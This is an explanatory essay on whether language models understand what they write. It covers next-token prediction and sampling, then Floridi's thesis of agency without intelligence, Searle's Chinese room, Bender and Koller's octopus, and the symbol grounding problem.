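# Do language models understand what they write? The claim that AI is agency without intelligence

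## How language models produce text, and what is meant by understanding, intelligence and agency

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their answers by repeating that prediction, one small piece of text at a time. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have argued over whether such systems understand what they write. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2023 that they act successfully without understanding anything. Others think that the models do understand, at least partly, and some deny that they act at all. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about the meanings of "understanding", "intelligence" and "agency". Each word has several senses, so two people who agree on everything a model does can still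 disagree about whether the word applies to it.

### From a prompt to a sentence

Before the network can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. A token need not mean anything by itself. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026).

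The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In these layers, a mechanism called attention adjusts each token's vector based on the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

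Out of the last layer comes a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The car won't start because the battery is", and pretend that only three words could follow: "flat", with a probability of 0.6, "cold", with 0.3, and "missing", with 0.1. (The numbers are invented.) A program picks one of the three, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If it picks "flat", and the network then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5, the probability of that two-token ending is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

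P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given all the preceding ones.

How the program picks is a separate choice. It can always take the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding, or it can sample, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, written T, sharpens or flattens the odds before the draw: the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1. For the three invented words, with rounding, that gives:

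| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| cold | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| missing | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A real vocabulary contains a great many very unlikely tokens, and unrestricted sampling will sooner or later pick one. The University of Washington's 2026 lecture *Large Language Models* illustrates this with the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues it with "the capital of France", and pure sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel". The usual remedy is nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. A share of 0.9 would exclude "missing" from the battery example.

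The same model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, because each answer is sampled from a range of possible answers. This variation matters for every later argument about what a model can do.

Training sets the probabilities. The network processes real text, and the penalty at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.6 for that token gives a penalty of about 0.5, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, often many billions of them, to reduce the total penalty.

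### What developers have added to prediction

A network with only this training continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training. They fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes an output more probable if it earns a reward, either because human raters preferred it or because it was correct.

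Post-training alters the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that it is more than a filter that makes an unchanged model polite. It has also become a large part of developing a model. For the largest of the six open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers used reinforcement learning to train separate experts in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged them into one model.

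Reinforcement learning also changed how models handle hard problems. A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Asked for 17 × 24, it might first write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. It then predicts the answer from text that includes these steps, so 408 is easy to predict. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI's o1 model showed in 2024 that training a model to produce longer chains of thought could improve its performance in mathematics and coding.

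Models can also use tools. When the output contains a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a piece of code to run, a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. If the program repeatedly feeds results back and prompts the model for the next step, the model can work through a task of many steps. Developers call this combination of model and program an agent. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that by the middle of 2026 new flagship models were evaluated mainly on long tasks of this kind.

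A claim about what "the model" can do should make clear what "the model" includes. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), distinguish a trained model from the same model with tools, and both from a larger ensemble that may include the person writing the prompts. A network that gets long multiplications wrong by itself may get them right with a calculator. Whether to credit the network or the ensemble depends on which one the question was about.

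### "It only predicts the next word"

The common remark that a language model predicts the next token accurately describes the output step. Even an agent that spends hours on a programming task emits one token at a time. "Predicts" is a slightly odd word after post-training, because the probabilities also reflect which outputs earned rewards and so no longer estimate how an ordinary document would continue. The main problem with the remark is that it leaves out how the network arrives at its probabilities.

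Predicting the next word can be difficult. To put a high probability on "Austin" after "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", a network must either have stored that exact sentence or have some way of getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The training penalty is the same in both cases. Keller and Eisenmann compare this with evolution, in which the simple criteria of survival and reproduction led to complex behaviour such as defending territory and forming social bonds. The comparison shows that a simple objective can produce complex processing, but not that it has done so in any particular model.

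Predicting one token at a time does not confine a model to short-range patterns. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves, roughly, that if some test could tell a model's next several tokens from real text, someone could use that test to improve the model's prediction of single tokens. No such test therefore remains for a model that has been trained far enough. The theorem guarantees that the model's output resembles the training text, including its mistakes, but not that the output is true.

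*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) lists studies in which networks carried information about tokens several places ahead, although on some artificial tasks researchers found that networks computed only what helped with the next token. The phrase "next-token prediction" could therefore describe a network with a detailed internal representation of its subject or an enormous table of memorised continuations. Researchers have to examine a given model to find out which of the two it resembles.

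### Senses of "understanding"

In the most demanding sense, understanding a sentence means consciously experiencing its meaning. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not yet experienced love, not that she has the wrong definition of the word. Whether language models understand in this sense is nearly impossible to settle at present, because no measure of experience is widely accepted. Even people's own feeling of having understood something is a poor guide to whether they have.

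A second sense of understanding concerns reference, or what words are about. Many philosophers think that what a word refers to depends on its history. People today can refer to Napoleon because they learned the name from others, in a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Language models learn from text written by people in such chains. Some philosophers conclude that the models' words refer too, while critics object that reference requires perception and action, or an intention to communicate.

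Understanding can also mean grasping why something is so. A pupil who can work out what would happen to the tides if there were two moons has at least some of this understanding, while one who has only memorised that the tides follow the moon lacks it. The philosopher James Woodward ties this to the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. Chen and colleagues point to a split here that runs through the whole debate about machines. Some theorists think understanding consists in giving the right answers, while others think it consists in having the right internal model of the matter and treat the answers only as evidence of that.

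Functional understanding, the least demanding of the four, is the capacity to use information appropriately across many tasks, whether or not the system has experiences. It comes in degrees and varies by subject. Lin says current models have a substantial amount of it in bounded domains but lack the human kind of understanding, which depends on a body and on experience.

### Intelligence and agency

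"Intelligence" is similarly ambiguous. According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, AI researchers since the 1950s have informally described machine intelligence as the ability to solve the problems that humans can solve, which is a standard of performance. When Floridi denies in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) that language models are intelligent, he means that they do not understand, reason or grasp meaning, however good their results are. "Successful but not intelligent" sounds almost like a contradiction to anyone who judges intelligence by performance.

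Floridi's notion of agency is correspondingly thin and doesn't require mental states. He and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders set it out in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), using three criteria. An agent responds to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity), can change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets cold, but its rule never changes. A thermostat that learns when the household gets up and starts heating beforehand comes much closer to meeting all three criteria.

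Floridi and Sanders add that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. The household sees the learning thermostat change its rules, but an engineer who reads its code sees one fixed program that does the learning, and at that level no rule has changed. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that the criteria do not mention goals, although people usually build artificial systems to fulfil some objective.

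Most philosophers of action use "agency" in a thicker sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the standard view, on which an agent is anything that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely connected to acting for reasons. If a woman turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting him still counts as something she did, because she turned on the light intentionally. The usual theory adds that her desires, beliefs and intentions caused her movement in the right way. Thick agency thus requires goals that are the agent's own and some grasp of how to reach them.

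Other positions fall in between. Some philosophers recognise a minimal agency in simple organisms that pursue goals without having beliefs. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, long-term planning and capacity to act for reasons.

### One explanation, several verdicts

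Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a car won't start on a freezing morning. The chatbot replies that cold slows the chemical reactions in the battery, so the battery delivers less current, and also thickens the engine oil, so the starter motor needs more current. This explanation is correct, but does the chatbot understand it?

One good answer is weak evidence of functional understanding, because the same sentences appear on many websites. The evidence is stronger if the system can also suggest a sensible test, or recognise that a car that fails to start in July probably has a different fault. To test whether it grasps why the car won't start, we can vary the case, for example by asking what would happen if the owner had kept the battery indoors overnight. The battery should then deliver more current, though the oil would still be thick. If the system answers a range of such questions correctly,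 people who equate understanding with ability will say that it understands, while those who require an internal model will want to examine its internals first.

Whether "battery" in the reply refers to batteries depends on the theory of reference, and asking more questions about cars will not settle it. The reply is not evidence for or against the model having conscious experience.

Suppose the chatbot is connected to a garage's ordering system, where it diagnoses a dead battery and buys a new one. It meets two of the conditions for thin agency, because it has responded to its surroundings and taken several steps without a new prompt. Whether it is adaptable is less clear, because its parameters stay fixed during use and any change in its behaviour has to come from the text and stored notes it receives. Thick agency would require it to have bought the battery for a reason and in pursuit of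 its own goal, which can't be established from the order form.

The driver probably cares only whether the explanation is right. That is a question about reliability, and its answer can differ from the answer about understanding. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP searches a table of past observations and is right on 83% of a test. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws, d = ½gt², but ignores air resistance and is right on only 76%. If either program understands falling objects, it is surely EQUATION, but LOOK-UP is more reliable on this test.

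The two questions are related. EQUATION will produce a sensible figure for a time that isn't in the table, while LOOK-UP can't produce one at all. Understanding is therefore one reason to expect good answers in untested cases. It doesn't guarantee them, since EQUATION will be badly wrong about a feather, and there are other grounds for trust, such as a long record of success or an independent check. A mechanic with a battery tester can check the chatbot's diagnosis without having a view on whether the chatbot understood it.

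## Floridi's argument that AI is agency without intelligence

Floridi published his argument as a seven-page editorial in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in March 2023, a little over three months after the release of ChatGPT. He was writing about GPT-3, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA, and he tested his examples on the 30 January version of ChatGPT. He calls the models' abilities extraordinary, but holds that they "do not think, reason or understand" and that they have nothing to do with the processes by which animals and people handle meaning. He spends most of the editorial trying to explain how both can be true.

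### Form without meaning

Floridi begins by describing a text as an arrangement of words that were already in the dictionary. The words are arrangements of letters, which a computer stores as strings of zeros and ones, and the zeros and ones are physical states such as a high or low current. All of this was known before 2023, but it was new that a machine could manage the zeros and ones so well that the resulting text often reads as if a person had written it. In his account, the machine works statistically on the formal structure of texts, without dealing with what they are about, and so gets results that people reach through meaning.

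Suppose a reader of Dante's poem and a language model both have to complete "Dante lost his way in a dark". The reader may answer "wood" because she remembers the scene. On Floridi's account, the model answers "wood" because of how words are distributed in its training text, without recalling any scene. The answers are identical, so good output alone is not evidence of understanding.

In the editorial, Floridi assumes without argument that statistical work on form rules out a grasp of meaning, and refers the reader to J. M. Bishop's 2021 paper *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*. This assumption matters a lot because a network that learns which words follow which might, in the process, build some internal model of what the words are about.

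Floridi only partly accepts the comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots", which the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues made in 2021. He objects that parrots have a real intelligence of their own, and that models recombine their training material into new text instead of repeating it. He prefers to compare models with a search engine's autocomplete, or with the mediocre students he used to tutor at Oxford, who took a little from each of a dozen recommended readings and handed in a coherent essay "without having understood much". The student comparison fits his thesis less well than he seems to notice, because a student who has understood little has still understood something, and Floridi claims that models understand nothing.

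### The name of Laura's mother's only daughter

The editorial's evidence is mostly a list of failures. The models of early 2023 invented references, made plain factual errors and got the numbers wrong in crochet patterns. Google lost over $100 billion in market value after Bard gave incorrect information in a demonstration. Floridi calls such failures catastrophic in the word's original sense of a sudden vertical drop. A model could write a passable summary of *The Divine Comedy* and then stumble over something trivial, whereas a weak student usually gets worse gradually as the questions get harder.

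Floridi's example of something trivial is a request for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Laura is a woman's name, so she must be that only daughter. ChatGPT did not give this answer, and Floridi describes its response as "kindly idiotic".

The mistake may have a statistical explanation. People seldom ask for a name they have just given, so in ordinary text a question that begins "What is the name of Laura's" usually leads to another name, or to an admission that the speaker doesn't know. A system that follows this pattern will fail in the rare cases where the answer is the name in the question. Small changes to the question would help test this explanation. The pattern gives the right result for "Luca's mother's only daughter", who is Luca's sister and isn't named in the question, but the wrong one for "Laura's father's only daughter". A system that can work out the family relations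 will answer all of these correctly, while one that has only learned to repeat the name in the question will call Luca's sister Luca.

Floridi expected his example to go out of date. He compares most such errors to zero-day exploits, attacks on security holes that a program's makers don't yet know about. These attacks tend to stop working once the makers find out. One sampled answer from one version shows that this version could miss an elementary inference. That is not enough to support Floridi's conclusion that the model understood nothing of the content. People also slip on questions of this sort. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.

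Floridi also takes a model's failures as signs that it does not understand, but its successes as signs that the tasks did not require understanding, so no test result could count against his view. His denial of understanding therefore has to rest on the claim about form and meaning, which the failures at best illustrate.

### Acting without understanding

Floridi sums up his view as *agere sine intelligere*, to act without understanding. Acting, in his sense, involves being able to learn as well as having effects. A sea wave can flatten a sandcastle, but it cannot learn to do anything different or better. ChatGPT could, in his view, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve its replies. He puts "learn" in quotation marks but counts the improvement as real.

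Floridi adds that nobody had encountered this form of agency before. In the past people dealt with animals, and believed they dealt with gods, ghosts and demons, but now they deal with agents they have made. Not every part of this seems new.

An immune system also gets better at fighting viruses with experience, but people don't generally think it understands them. ChatGPT was new mainly because its task was to converse and write prose.

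This notion of agency is older than chatbots. It goes back to the three criteria that Floridi and Sanders set out in 2004: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), Floridi explains why something like these is necessary. If an agent were simply anything that produces an effect on its environment, an earthquake would be one. He then sorts some examples by what a video camera would show in about 30 seconds:

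| Example | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | no | no | no |
| Pendulum | no | yes | no |
| Solar system | no | yes | yes |
| Postbox | yes | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | no | yes |
| Juggernaut | yes | yes | no |
| Alice, a human being | yes | yes | yes |

An agent needs a "yes" in every column, so only Alice qualifies. (The thermostat's row is puzzling, because a few pages later Floridi describes a hospital thermostat as neither autonomous nor adaptive.)

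The camera fixes the level of abstraction. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) formally define a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of possible values, together with a statement of the feature it stands for. Someone tasting a wine records its acidity, colour and fruit, while someone buying it records the price, vintage and supplier. Both lists describe the same bottle, and each suits its purpose. Similarly, a stone does not interact with anything when someone watches it for ten seconds, but it erodes over a long enough period.

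The fullest example in *The Ethics of Information* is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961 and modelled with matchboxes. It has a box for each of the 304 positions it can face, and coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses the game, the operator removes the beads drawn during it. After a draw, the operator replaces each of those beads with two of the same colour, and after a win, with four.

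In an invented example, a box contains two beads for each of three moves, so each move has a probability of 2/6, or 0.33. If Menace draws a red bead and wins, the box then contains five red beads out of nine, and the probability of the red move rises to 0.56. If Menace loses instead, the box contains one red bead out of five, and the probability falls to 0.20. After enough games, Menace never loses.

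Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose its moves, but cannot see it learn. Over a long tournament its play visibly improves, so at that level it is adaptable as well, and therefore an agent. An observer who also looks inside the boxes and reads the operator's instructions sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads. At that level Menace does not adapt, so it is not an agent.

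Floridi does not specify a level of abstraction for ChatGPT in the 2023 editorial. A single conversation resembles a single game of noughts and crosses, since the model's parameters stay fixed throughout. The learning he has in mind is visible only across versions, as the developer trains the model further, and then it is arguably the model and developer together that adapt.

Floridi and Sanders deliberately left minds out of the three criteria. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they wanted to discuss the good and harm that artificial agents do without first settling whether those agents have mental states. Floridi makes the same point with a thought experiment in his 2013 book. A human and a program each look after hospital patients, make decisions and revise their procedures in light of earlier treatments. An observer who sees only this behaviour cannot tell which is which. Floridi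 thinks that whether either acts intentionally becomes relevant only when somebody asks who is morally responsible.

Agency without a mind is therefore possible by definition, and some matchboxes and beads were enough to achieve it in 1961. Floridi's 2023 thesis adds that agency of this kind now succeeds at tasks, such as writing an essay, that people had only ever managed by understanding something. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, doubts both that the models lack intelligence and that they are agents. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, denies that existing AI systems are agents in a way comparable to organisms.

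### The argument, premise by premise

Floridi does not number his steps, but the argument can go as follows:

1. Language models work statistically on the form of texts, and not on their meaning.
2. Anything that works only in this way does not understand, reason or grasp meaning, and so is not intelligent.
3. Language models are therefore not intelligent (from 1 and 2).
4. Anything that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at a suitable level of abstraction is an agent, with or without a mind.
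5. Language models are interactive, autonomous and adaptable at such a level.
6. Language models process texts very successfully, often so well that readers cannot tell the result from a person's work.
7. **First conclusion:** some successful agents are not intelligent, so agency has split from intelligence (from 3, 4, 5 and 6).
8. Language models fail suddenly, invent facts and sometimes miss elementary inferences.
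9. **Second conclusion:** people should not rely on language models for complex reasoning or crucial information.

The first conclusion follows from the premises. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which in turn depends on what "intelligent" means. In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano makes the same point about problem-solving, saying that whether it counts as intelligence depends on the definition. For someone who defines intelligence by performance, premise 6 is a reason to reject step 3.

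The second conclusion is in worse shape. Floridi states it in the abstract, and the body of the editorial supports it only with the list of failures. As advice to someone using ChatGPT in March 2023 that was enough, since a tool that invents references is a bad source of crucial information whatever the reason. But those failures belonged to particular models. They give no reason to think that later models will fail in the same way, and so they cannot support a lasting conclusion about language models in general. For that the argument needs a further premise, something like this:

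- Reliable performance in complex reasoning, and on crucial information, requires understanding.

Together with step 3, this directly implies the second conclusion, including for future models. But it is in tension with the first conclusion. Floridi's main claim is that AI has separated "the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". If a machine can write a good essay on Dante without understanding anything, it is not obvious why it would need understanding to produce a valid proof or the correct dose of a medicine.

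He could reply that a system without understanding might do well on most questions, particularly familiar ones, and then fail without warning on an unfamiliar one. This would explain the brittleness he describes and make the two conclusions consistent. The extra premise is then an empirical claim about how systems without understanding behave in new cases, and a handful of failures by early chatbots is weak evidence for it.

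A system can give reliable answers without understanding them. A pocket calculator has no understanding of multiplication, but it can correctly multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. In a footnote, Floridi describes ChatGPT passing mathematical questions to Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers. On his view neither understands mathematics, yet people connect them to get better answers than ChatGPT would give by itself. Somebody could accept his account of understanding and still rely on such a combination for arithmetic.

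### The best author, and the later versions of the thesis

Despite his warnings about language models, Floridi concludes that the best author is "a human being using an LLM proficiently and insightfully", rather than a model or a person alone.

Floridi gives the example of asking ChatGPT to summarize *The Divine Comedy* in 50 words. The summary ran over the limit and called the poem an epic. Floridi says it is a tragedy, and that Dante himself suggested this, but Dante called it a comedy. Floridi still thought the summary was better than a mediocre student's. A student who had to find its faults, discover that critics disagree about the genre and correct the text would learn a good deal about the poem. In the 1990s he gave his Oxford students similar advice about Descartes' *Meditations*, telling them to take the electronic text, improve the translation, paraphrase the obscure passages and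 try to strengthen the arguments. He thinks being able to correct an encyclopedia entry on a topic is a better sign of knowing the topic than being able to write one.

In this arrangement the person supplies the understanding. This works well for a teacher of Italian literature reading a summary of Dante, but less well for someone who consults a model because they don't know the answer, as is usually the case with crucial information.

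Floridi has since moved to Yale, where he founded the Digital Ethics Center, and he has extended the first conclusion from language models to AI in general. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, an announcement of a lecture he gave at Ohio State University, describes AI as systems that act effectively and solve problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". He suggests that people stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are and how we should respond to their growing presence. This description does not mention the brittleness that was prominent in 2023. The thesis does not depend on brittleness, because if systems perform better but still do not understand, the split between agency and intelligence is only more striking.

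The thesis appeared again in 2026 in Floridi's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a New Form of Agency". Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli included it in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, paired with a chapter by Nyholm on whether to define AI in terms of agency at all. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, a discussion of Floridi's 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, he considers "artificial intelligence" a misnomer for artificial agency and is preparing a book titled *Artificial Agency*.

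The same discussion also addresses how action without intelligence can succeed, which the editorial does not. Floridi says it succeeds because people adapt the environment to the machine, which he calls enveloping. A dishwasher can clean plates without the skills of a person at a sink because its designers have enclosed the plates in a box where hot water and detergent are enough. He expects AI to do best at tasks that people can turn into something like chess, where the rules fix every possible move in advance, and worse at tasks more like football, where the rules forbid some actions and leave the rest open.

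If this is right, whether to rely on a system depends heavily on the task and on how people have arranged it. Machines would be very well suited to some complex reasoning, such as formal proof. A proof has fixed rules for which steps are allowed, so it is much more like chess than football. Advising a patient who has described her symptoms badly is closer to football.

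## The case that learning from text cannot give understanding

Floridi assumes that a system working statistically on the form of texts cannot grasp their meaning, but others have argued for this claim. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used a thought experiment, the Chinese room, to argue that no computer understands anything merely because it runs the right program. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue more narrowly that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Developers could avoid Bender and Koller's objection by training a system on more than text, but Searle's would apply whatever program they wrote.

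### The Chinese room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs", Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he has boxes of Chinese characters and an English rule book for choosing which characters to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it, all in Chinese. The rules are so good that, by following them, he passes back answers that read like a native speaker's.

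The stories resemble those that the computer scientist Roger Schank's programs processed in the 1970s. A man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat it? Given the story in English, Searle answers "no" because he understands it. In Chinese he also gives the right answer, without knowing that the story has anything to do with hamburgers. He is doing everything that a computer running the program would do, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. In later work he put the argument in steps:

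1. Programs are purely formal: they operate on symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about things.
3. Operating on symbols by their shape is not enough to give them content.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for having a mind.

The room is meant to support step 3. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine. He thought that brains understand because of their particular causal powers, and that a simulated brain would not understand, just as a simulated rainstorm would not make anyone wet.

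Critics soon objected that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes. The whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, much as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

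That reply isn't decisive, because the man's ignorance doesn't show that the system fails to understand. If the memorised rules amount to a second mind running on his brain, he may have no access to what it understands, just as he has no access to how his own brain recognises a face. Searle complained that his critics assumed that the system understands, and he had a point, because nobody has shown that it does.

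Intuition about the room is also hard to trust, because we picture a man with a thick manual. If the rule book were a fairly small language model with 10 billion parameters, producing one token would take roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 20 billion in all. A man who did one operation a second, day and night, would need more than 600 years to finish.

Another objection is that the room has no contact with the world. If the computer controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for hamburgers would be connected with actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only send more characters into the room, and the man would process them without knowing where they came from. He added that anyone who calls for a robot has conceded that handling symbols is not enough. He is right about that, but his answer about the camera again depends on what the man knows. If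 a symbol is about hamburgers because hamburgers reliably cause it, the connection exists whether or not the man is aware of it.

Even if Searle is right, his argument gives no reason to distrust a language model's answers, because he stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. The room has functional understanding and lacks only the kind that involves a mind. Bender and Koller make the riskier claim that a system trained only on text will eventually get things wrong.

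### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller use "form" for any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, an intent being whatever a speaker wants to get across or bring about:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. M contains every pair (e, i) in which someone can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand e is to recover i from it. Listeners do this with the help of conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same in every context. In "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera", convention connects "Napoleon" with the emperor, but the listener has to work out that the speaker means a pose with one hand inside the coat. Conventional meaning also links language to something outside it.

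In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is good at statistics, and in time he can predict B's replies very accurately. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

Small talk goes well, because it only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!" to messages with similar wording, so O sends that. A is satisfied, although she has supplied all the meaning herself. Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O cannot help, and A will notice the deception unless the bear kills her first. When Bender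 and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store.

The story combines two claims. One is that expressions alone don't contain enough information to determine what they are paired with outside language. The other is that a learner who lacks those pairings will eventually reveal that he lacks them.

The second claim has held up badly. Bender and Koller argue that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding, but a learner can also find a rule that covers new cases. They report that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and suggest that this is beyond any pure language model. Yet GPT-3, which learned by predicting text and came out the same year, did well on two-digit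 addition and subtraction, according to *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024). Either text can teach some of the meaning of number words, or a system can add without knowing what they mean. Floridi would presumably choose the latter, but then we can no longer predict that a system will fail at addition because it lacks meaning.

In the bear case, too, O fails partly because he has overheard only two people chatting. If he had also read advice on bears from a few national parks, he could have told A not to run, and she might have lived. But he still couldn't have picked out a bear from a row of animals.

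The first claim depends entirely on what is in the training material. Bender and Koller mean any system trained only to predict strings, and they allow it as much text as anyone likes. They also discuss several kinds of material that go beyond plain English text:

| Training material | Could a system learn meaning from it? |
|---|---|
| English text and a separate pile of unlabelled photographs | No |
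| Java programs without their inputs and outputs | No |
| Java programs with tests that state the right output, if the learner can recognise them as tests | Conceivably |
| Text paired with photographs | Conceivably, as far as the photographs capture the speaker's intent |
| Conversations with signs of whether the message got across | Conceivably, in part |

Bender and Koller chose Java because a program's meaning is easy to state as the function from its inputs to its outputs. They think that code alone does not contain this meaning. Comments and tutorials in ordinary training text often explain what code does, but they think these would not help a system that also cannot interpret English.

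### What text gives away about its writers

Bender and Koller call it hopeless to reconstruct communicative intents from forms alone. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas partly disagrees. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), he argues that language models sometimes form partial representations of writers' beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text the models generate. Inferring what a person believes and wants helps to predict what they will write next. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". The writer's belief is presumably false and rare, but a good prediction has to fit the other things such a writer would believe.

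Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and the rest believed both. Each article contained ten propositions by a single author, with no label of the author's type. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When he set the network's initial state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the articles it generated were consistent with that type.

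Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network turned out to predict with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit at a high or low value.

These results count against calling the task "hopeless". Whether a reviewer wants to recommend a pair of trousers is part of a communicative intent, and the network picked it up from text alone. But the encyclopedia experiment shows that this may involve very little. The network needed only to learn which propositions occur together, so it could have sorted the authors equally well if Andreas had replaced every proposition with an arbitrary code number. It recovered the pattern of the authors' beliefs but had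 nothing to show that those beliefs were about cats or elephants.

Andreas claims no more than this. He says the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, because the articles it generates contradict each other. He also describes a case where GPT-3 models a writer's mind incorrectly. The narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then two sentences later remembers her mother always making it for her.

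### Words explained by other words

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the missing connection between words and things the symbol grounding problem. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never gets from the characters to the things they stand for.

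Harnad's solution was to ground a basic set of symbols in the ability to recognise things by sight or another sense, and to build the rest from those. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will then recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. On this view, only some words need to be connected directly to the world. A network trained only on text has no such connections, so all its descriptions depend on other descriptions.

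Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022) that much of meaning does not consist of links to objects. They defend a version of conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Knowing what a postage stamp is, for example, means knowing about letters, postal services and payment. Someone who could pick out stamps by their perforated edges but knew none of this would hardly have the concept. The word "unicorn" also has a meaning, although there are no unicorns. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers cannot tell from a model's training data whether it has captured meaning, and have to look at how its internal states relate to one another.

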